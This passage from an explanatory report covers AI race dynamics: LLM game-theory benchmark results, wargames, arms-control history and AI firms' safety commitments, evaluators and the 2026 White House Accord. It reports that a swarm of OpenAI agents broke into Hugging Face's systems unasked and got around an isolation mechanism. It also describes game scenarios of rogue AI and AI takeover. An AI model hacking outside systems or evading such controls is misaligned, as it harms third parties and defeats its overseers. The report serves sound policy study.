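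The designers tested 15 models, mostly from 2025, with the same model playing both sides. On average, the models reached the best joint outcome in 61% of the scenarios. Some of the results were:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 63% |
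| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 35% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 57% | 61% |

Gemini 3 Flash behaved much as a self-interested player would, defecting in most prisoner's dilemmas and cooperating in most stag hunts. GPT-5.2 showed the reverse pattern, cooperating more often in prisoner's dilemmas, where it had a reason to defect, than in stag hunts. The two models have the same overall score, which hides this difference. If a model like GPT-5.2 were advising a government and misjudged a stag hunt, it could talk the government out of an agreement that both sides wanted.

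The results also depended on how the games were presented. In prisoner's dilemmas and games of Chicken, adding the numerical payoffs to the stories cut the share of best joint outcomes by about 11 percentage points on average. (In Chicken, each side wants the other to give way, but both do worst if neither does.) When the designers removed the prisoner's dilemma stories and left only the numbers, the models defected about 91% of the time. Much of their cooperation seems to have depended on the description of what was at stake for other people.

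The designers also told six models that an institution was in place to help. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side worked best, raising the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points from a baseline of 62%. Binding contracts added only 3 points overall and made outcomes worse in Chicken. Models that were told the other side would give way often did not give way themselves, and the share of games in which neither side did rose from 6% to 38%. Exchanging messages raised that share to 26%.

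These institutions existed only in the instructions, so the gains show that models tend to follow a mediator's recommendation when told to trust it, but not that rivals would accept or obey a mediator. It is also uncertain how closely the stories resemble real decisions, because GPT-5.1 both wrote and screened them, and people checked only 30.

### If AI systems advise or negotiate

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of frontier models in simulated nuclear crises, notes that AI systems already help armed forces with logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support. It adds that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. But a model that only gives advice can still influence a person's decision, especially when time is short.

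These tests suggest that a government's choice of AI supplier could affect how hawkish its advice is. Claude models were relatively cautious in both the race and *GT-HarmBench*, while Gemini models raced often and mostly defected in prisoner's dilemmas. Apart from Gemini 3 Flash, the two studies tested different Claude and Gemini models, so the pattern may reflect how each company trains its models, though it could change with the next release. The effect of a single sentence about an executive's attitude to risk is probably a greater concern. An official who wanted support for racing could get it by changing the instructions, and superiors who saw only the advice would not know. Keeping a record of instructions and putting the same question to several models would make this harder to hide.

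A cooperative model can also be a poor negotiator against an uncooperative one. *GT-HarmBench* matched different models with one another, and results were 6 points worse on average than when models faced copies of themselves. The most cooperative models suffered most of the loss. Developers may therefore face pressure to train models that bargain harder, unless each side can check that the other's systems will keep to a deal.

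### Simulation games

Role-playing games include things that these experiments leave out, such as domestic politics and sudden crises. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, teams play states, such as the United States and China, and AI developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Its facilitators ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play. They observed that international agreements emerged repeatedly, though players often had trouble making them last, and that good outcomes nearly always required cooperation between players who began with strong reasons to compete.

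The facilitators' observations are useful because they have watched many groups face the same problem. But the lessons depend on their judgement, and they also helped to shape the games. How often racing ends badly in a game depends partly on how dangerous its designers made racing. If the rules reward safety work and punish haste, cooperative teams will tend to do well, whether or not the real technology works that way.

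The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has since run hundreds of such exercises, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. In each "Day After" exercise, participants face a crisis caused by advanced AI and advise the US president on how to respond.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of "Two Moonshots", a scenario in which China launches a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has already reached AGI and asks the government for help. Participants who worried most about falling behind recommended holding China back or speeding up American work. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

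The players therefore disagreed, much like the theorists, about how much the winner gains and how likely a catastrophe is. Those who expected a lasting advantage from reaching AGI first wanted faster and more aggressive action, even if that bypassed the government's usual procedures. The players also had to judge whether the Chinese timetable and the company's announcement were credible. They wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly, since otherwise it could start racing in response to an exaggerated one.

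Other exercises in the series put less emphasis on rivalry. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of "Robot Insurgency", in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) cover "Viral Uplift", a scenario about a biological threat. They recommend better monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread, which an agreement between states would also need. Girven, who co-wrote that report, describes the exercises as a growing body of evidence about how people reason under deep uncertainty. The exercises do provide such evidence, but participants in Washington can't show how Chinese leaders would respond.

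The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used in his model, also has a tabletop exercise that it offers to outside groups (*About Us*). Two games with different starting assumptions had opposite results. In one, an unusually worried and competent American government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, the worried and competent government was China's, and the AI systems won easily. China may have done worse because a country that is behind has less to offer or threaten. With only one game of each kind, the players' skill or luck could also explain the difference.

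### Better tests of the same questions

An experiment can show cause and effect in an artificial setting if the researchers change one thing and assign participants at random. The human race study came close to this only when it varied the maximum risk, and it tested those groups at different times. A few changes to the same game would answer more important questions. Researchers could test whether recklessness spreads by secretly replacing the rival with a program that chooses Safe or Unsafe at random. They could test the effect of inspection by letting only half the pairs see each other's choices, and imitate a shared catastrophe by making one company's setback wipe out both companies' earnings.

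Language models make such variations easy to run. *AI Arms and Influence* suggests running thousands of games with them, but adds that researchers first have to learn where models reason like people and where they don't. Data from people in race experiments allow a first comparison, and the differences are already large.

Simulation games have no control group, and their designers write the rules. A single game may be enough to show that a sequence of events is plausible or to expose a problem that planners had missed, but estimating the effect of a policy takes many more. For example, designers would need about 190 games, half of them randomly assigned to include an inspection system, to have an 80% chance of detecting that inspections raise the share of games ending in agreement from 40% to 60%. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising are too few, but a programme the size of RAND's could run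 enough if it used one scenario throughout.

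## The record of past agreements to restrain weapons and technologies

States have often had to choose between arms races and restraint, and they have mostly raced. In 2016 they spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces, or 2.2% of world output, and few agreements limited what they could buy. If two rivals each add 100 missiles, both are poorer and neither gains an advantage over the other, so both would benefit from agreeing not to build them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman try to explain why states seldom make such agreements.

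### Why inspection is hard to accept

The usual explanation for why arms control is rare is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. But inspectors also learn other things, such as how to attack the military base they are checking for banned missiles.

Their model has one state that could arm secretly and a rival that watches it. Suppose a year of secret work costs the state 1 and has a 20% chance of producing the weapon. Compared with the agreement collapsing, having the weapon is worth 40 more to the state, and keeping the agreement is worth 10 more. A year of cheating then brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 40 − 1 = 7. But the state loses the 10 from keeping the agreement if the work succeeds or the rival discovers it. If the rival detects unfinished work with probability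 τ, the expected loss is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8τ), which exceeds 7 once τ is above 62.5%. If the weapon is harder to build and a year's work has only a 10% chance of success, the expected loss exceeds the gain once τ is above about 22%.

Security limits how much inspection a state can safely accept. Beyond some level of openness, its rival would gain more from using what it has learned to attack or rearm than from keeping the agreement. If that point comes when inspections can catch half of all cheating, the two states can agree to limit the slow weapon but not the fast one.

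States don't need inspectors if spies and satellites alone can detect enough cheating. The great powers' naval treaties between the world wars limited battleships, which were hard to hide because they took years to build in open shipyards. Satellites later allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to limit long-range missiles in the SALT I agreement of 1972, after similar talks had failed in 1964.

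States make no agreement if they need inspectors but cannot safely admit them. Between the world wars, Britain refused inspections of its land and air forces because they would have revealed how few supplies it had, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had suspended its banned weapons programmes. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting against him. American officials took the obstruction as proof that Saddam still had something to hide.

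Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 Iraq War would not have happened without this trade-off. That is hard to establish, because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam as well as disarm him. Coe and Vaynman also note that the arms races they study make up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. This shows that their cases matter, but not that the trade-off caused that share of arming.

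### Five agreements compared

The dates below are those when each agreement took effect, except for the Baruch Plan, which never did.

| Agreement | What it limited | How parties checked | Cost of cheating | Who gained | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (proposed 1946) | Atomic bombs and the work leading to them | International ownership and inspection | Swift punishment, possibly atomic attack | Mainly the United States, in the early stages | Never began |
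| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | Bombs for all but five states | Inspectors at nuclear sites | From sanctions to war | The five, and states whose neighbours stayed unarmed | 56 years so far |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | All biological weapons | No inspectors | Almost nothing | Potential victims, but also cheats | 51 years so far |
| INF (1988) and the START treaties (from 1994) | US and Russian nuclear missiles and warheads | On-site inspection, data exchange and satellites | The other side could stop complying | Both sides, about equally | INF 31 years; New START 15 |
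| Montreal Protocol (1989) | Chemicals that destroy ozone | National reports and air sampling | Lost trade and funding | Nearly everyone | 37 years so far |

### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage dangerous nuclear work and license the rest. The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that the United States could have stopped partway through, after learning the Soviet secrets, and lost very little.

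Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, compared the negotiations to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. He said Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

Days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Under his plan, all countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, and each would set its own penalties for violations. In December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

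A fairer order would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin had been fully committed to building a bomb since August 1945, and that many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought Soviet industry was far too backward to catch up soon. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most American planners. A country that overestimates its lead will see little reason to trade that lead away while it still has it.

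### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them. The other members agreed not to acquire them in return for help with civil nuclear power and a promise that the five would work towards disarmament. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a tacit partnership between the United States and the Soviet Union, which both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. It also reports that Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, forecast that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973. The only new nuclear powers by then were China and, most experts believe, Israel.

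Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than could build them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since countries such as Germany and Japan also had American protection. South Africa gave up its weapons, secretly dismantling seven devices by 1991 and declaring them two years later, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2023).

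Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at first focused on nuclear material that governments had declared. Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, secretly enriched uranium elsewhere, and inspectors discovered the extent of its programme only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. They then carried out 573 inspections in about six years, according to *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), a report by Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate. Excluding continuous monitoring, these inspections took 5,057 person-days, equivalent to keeping just over two inspectors in the country at all times.

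In May 1997, the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, which the agency regards as a milestone (IAEA 1999). The protocol is voluntary. According to the IAEA, 144 of the 191 states with inspection agreements had an Additional Protocol in force by June 2025. The IAEA made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024.

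Punishment has been much less consistent than inspection. North Korea left the treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and has kept its weapons despite sanctions. The United States invaded Iraq after Iraq's programme had ended, and joined Israel in bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Other governments could reasonably conclude that having the bomb is what protects a country. Members are also divided about the treaty. The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*.

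### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, make or keep biological weapons, but it created no body to check compliance. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and many governments thought such weapons had little military use. That made them easy to ban and gave negotiators less reason to insist on inspection.

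The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of laboratories and factories, and the programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the Soviet Union faced almost no consequences. A scientist who defected in 1989 revealed the scale of the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

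From 1995 to 2001, diplomats tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft because it thought inspectors would miss cheating and expose the secrets of its drug companies and defence research. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the inspections were too intrusive to be safe and still too weak to detect violations. Violations are hard to detect because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a small laboratory looks much the same in either case.

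### Counting missiles on site

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. Their launchers were mobile and could evade satellites, so each side needed inspectors. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but later decided it could not accept them at its own factories. It then proposed access to a single production site, where a sensor could detect a banned missile as it left without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that inspections would embarrass their armed forces more than weaken them. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of deploying a banned missile.

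The START treaties covered long-range weapons. New START, the last of them, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. During the 18 inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, inspectors picked a missile at short notice and counted its warheads, which the host could cover as long as inspectors could still tell how many there were. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* reports that the two countries carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications about their forces in the treaty's first nine years.

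Exchanging the same information became more dangerous when relations deteriorated. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. According to an account from the Russian International Affairs Council, Russia finally decided to do so because it had to report where its bombers were while Ukraine was striking Russian airbases, apparently with American intelligence.

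The limits outlasted the inspections by several years. Using satellites and other intelligence, American officials found no large breach after the suspension, though they thought Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without a binding limit on long-range nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. Russia had offered to observe the main limits for another year, without verification, but the United States let the treaty lapse. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says both arsenals could nearly double if each side fully loaded every missile and bomber, but considers this very unlikely.

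On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that there are still no negotiations on a replacement for New START. Past treaties nevertheless contributed to large cuts. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, though the end of the Cold War also made cuts easier.

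### Trade restrictions and payments

The Montreal Protocol has been the most successful of the five. It first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Members later agreed to phase out CFCs and extended the controls to nearly 100 substances. They have eliminated about 99% of these substances, and every country in the United Nations has joined.

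The protocol restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, which made membership more valuable as more countries joined. Suppose staying out saves a country 5 a year but costs it 0.1 in lost trade for each member. The country would lose 2 if there were 20 members, so it would stay out, but it would lose 10 if there were 100, so it would join. The tipping point is 50 members. The restrictions thus helped turn a temptation to free-ride into an assurance game, in which each country prefers to join if enough others do.

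Poorer countries had done little to damage the ozone layer and needed cheap refrigeration, so the Montreal Protocol gave them an extra ten years to comply. Since 1991, a fund financed by richer members has spent more than $4 billion helping them replace ozone-depleting chemicals. The fund also helped with enforcement, because a country that cheated could lose this money.

The economics of the Montreal Protocol were unusually favourable. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the original cuts would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The agency expected the country to gain about $1.4 trillion even if it acted alone. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, was also well placed to sell substitutes. The protocol is therefore weak evidence that payments and trade restrictions could restrain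 countries that expect to profit from defecting.

The Montreal Protocol does show how helpful independent detection can be. In 2018 scientists reported that annual emissions of one banned CFC had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012. Researchers used air monitoring to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

### Which features carry over to AI

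Private ownership makes AI easier to inspect in one respect. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections of civilian sites to reveal fewer military secrets, and most frontier models run in commercial data centres. But armed forces increasingly use the same models, and developers have valuable secrets too, such as training methods and model weights. Whether inspectors can check the chips without seeing those secrets depends partly on engineering. Private companies can also lobby against limits, and they have no substitute product that would earn as much as frontier AI.

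*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the basic dilemma that states want to limit military competition without losing valuable civilian uses. The same problem defeated limits on air forces between the wars, because factories could switch quickly from airliners to bombers. Coe and Vaynman observe that the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles and aircraft, including civilian ones, which would have been much easier to check but far too expensive. A ban on all very large training runs would involve a similar trade-off. Inspectors would not have to judge what each model was for, but everyone would lose the civilian benefits.

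A battleship took years to build, so a rival had time to notice and respond. A developer with enough chips could break a limit on AI training within months, so detection would have to be quicker and more reliable. Rules also go out of date, and the Montreal Protocol offers a useful model for updating them. A two-thirds majority of its members can tighten the schedule for a chemical it already covers, and the change binds all members.

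Advanced chips come from very few factories, so inspectors could count them. But the number of chips needed to train a given model falls as methods improve, while the amount of uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon. If the number of chips needed fell by two thirds a year, a model that took 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 in three years. A fixed limit on chips would soon miss dangerous projects, and a limit that kept falling would cover more and more ordinary ones.

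After South Africa dismantled its seven nuclear devices, inspectors could examine the materials and records, but a developer that deletes an AI model can't easily prove that no copy exists. Biological weapons are a closer comparison, since a whole stockpile can be regrown from a hidden sample of bacteria. But copied weights still need chips to run on, and serving a frontier model to millions of users takes a great many. An agreement could therefore limit new training and large-scale use more reliably than possession.

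### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman have both cited the IAEA as a model for governing AI. Critics think the comparison is misleading. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) points out that the agency's inspectors check that civil nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. AI has no equivalent material, unless chips can serve the same purpose.

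*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, gives three reasons to reject the comparison. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. Nobody can withhold AI's ingredients the way suppliers can withhold enriched uranium, because smugglers move chips, China can develop its own, and software spreads. Even an old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. The commentary argues that better models are bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

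These objections are strongest against attempts to keep useful AI from most countries. They are weaker against an agreement among a few frontier developers, which would need to cover only the largest data centres. The point about gradual value even supports limits. Coe and Vaynman argue that holding a country to 100 nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to none, because a few extra weapons then matter less. By the same reasoning, pacing should be easier to verify than a total ban, provided a small breach can't quickly grow into a decisive lead. Recursive self-improvement could remove pacing's advantage, and the commentary accepts that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead.

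Standards bodies would not solve the problem of racing either. Airlines have strong reasons to follow common safety rules because they want to land in one another's countries, but a state that hopes to win a military contest has much less reason to accept limits on how fast it develops AI.

Zaidi and Dafoe defend the nuclear comparison as a source of lessons while listing many differences. A country with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back gains little from more, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. The world had also seen what the bomb could do at Hiroshima before negotiations began, and AI may provide no such warning. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* takes a middle position and describes the norms that made nuclear weapons taboo as valuable. Norms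 don't depend on counting anything, but governments can endorse them publicly and break them in secret, as the Soviet Union did with its germ weapons programme.

### Agreements nobody attempted

The famous treaties are a biased sample. Suppose states might have limited 100 technologies, but negotiated over only 20, signed agreements on 10 and kept 7. A historian who studied only the signed agreements would find a success rate of 70%, but the rate across all 100 technologies would be 7%. Historians can study failed negotiations, such as those over the Baruch Plan, in archives, but they may find no record of an idea that a minister dismissed before anyone proposed it.

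Selection also makes inspection look more effective than it would be elsewhere. States admitted inspectors under the INF Treaty because they had found a way to do so safely, so the treaty's record can't show what would happen where states had not found one. Coe and Vaynman reduce this problem by including failed talks, but their evidence excludes talks that never started. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the related point that experts on current nuclear diplomacy concentrate on how to verify an agreement, though rivals first have to be willing to make one.

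Some restraint does not appear in the record of agreements because no agreement was needed. A country may forgo a weapon it considers useless, as the United States did with germ weapons before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. A wider comparison in War on the Rocks finds that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. This is encouraging for AI, though it does not show how often rivals reach agreement.

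## How AI companies have kept and changed their safety commitments

The companies that build frontier AI have so far restrained themselves mainly by making promises, whereas states restrain one another by treaty. The companies' record since 2023 shows how those promises changed as competition grew. It shows less clearly why the promises changed, because companies were not randomly assigned to face rivals or work alone.

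### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models for dangers before release and to protect model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 on the commitments, based on what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting weights the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Those scores may be low partly because companies keep their security measures secret to avoid helping thieves.

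The commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were stronger. Signatories, eventually 20 of them, agreed to publish frameworks saying which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below that level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that 12 companies had frameworks of this general kind by early 2026, so at least eight signatories did not. In 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing detailed safety information. Google said it was honouring them. The promise to stop is harder to check than the promise to publish, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them.

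### Clauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. If a model became capable enough to, for example, help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place, and it would pause development until they were ready. Williams and Freund point out that the policy always allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in response to rivals. At first, it could do so only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

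OpenAI included a similar clause in its April 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework. The clause says OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had actually changed and announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

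These conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its standards, but the limit still depends on the least careful rival. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of attempts to misuse a model and a rival's block 50%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they blocked only 60% and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that overall risk had hardly changed, because anyone who wanted to misuse a model could already use the rival's.

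In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update, recommends safeguards for the whole industry but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company cites a "collective action problem", arguing that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive quoted by Semafor said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

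An appendix to the policy contains two promises to delay, both of which apply only to what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
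- **Every close rival is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all rivals with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

The second promise matches how a player behaves in an assurance game. But Anthropic has made no promise about the case that matters most in the race models, where a close rival is careless. It says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". A careful but secretive rival has the same effect as a careless one, because Anthropic would lack the evidence it needs. If five such rivals each had an independent 80% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all five would do so would be about 33%.

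A model also counts as highly capable only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's help has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. Under the policy's definition, doubling a rate of 9-fold improvement a year means reaching 81-fold a year. In July Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI's help. A company could therefore come to rely heavily on AI to do its research without triggering either promise.

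Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's revised policy at first but came to view it more favourably. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to pause if it declared that a model had reached a threshold, which gave it a reason not to declare it. The new policy requires a public report on overall risk every three to six months, including risks from some models Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards. But protection against theft by foreign states is now only an industry-wide recommendation, and Anthropic still largely judges its own progress. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the reports.

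### From the employees' letter to the White House accord

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They appealed to the government rather than to their employers, which suggests that many insiders doubted that one company could slow down alone. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to.

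OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach included new monitoring that added about 20% in compute overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated the company's Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to receive that rating, and said that the rating required stronger safeguards. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, though OpenAI says the team still exists. The New York Times found that executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu.

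In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful ones go wrong. Two things had since convinced him to slow down. AI was speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident showed what a misaligned swarm might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. An extra year or two spent on alignment could, in his view, greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

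1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who check that it is keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

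Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call to slow down. Chatbot subscribers soon sued the three men's companies and Anthropic, alleging that the leaders' support for slowing down was an illegal agreement. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI, too, would give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies building frontier models:

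1. Internal controls on models' capabilities and alignment, during training as well as after release, including measures to stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees all of this.

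The accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The signatories had already adopted several of the practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI, for example, had a mechanism to isolate its models from the web, but the model behind the Hugging Face breach got around it. The second and third layers are probably the most useful part of the accord because they are meant to find existing controls that don't work.

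### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test models mainly shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and outsiders can't learn about those just by testing the model.

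Within days of Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consultancy Accenture. Each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). The non-profit METR began work inside Anthropic in October (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero reports that METR sent six people and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic can, however, require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

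In November, OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research and Transluce have published their terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

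| Evaluator and host | Team and duration | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; Amodei promised ongoing access | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training records and researchers | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
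| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A few models, selected safety tests and records of past runs | Nothing about models used only internally; OpenAI can ask for redactions |

Transluce describes its access to OpenAI as "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't already approved. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they can disclose the refusal.

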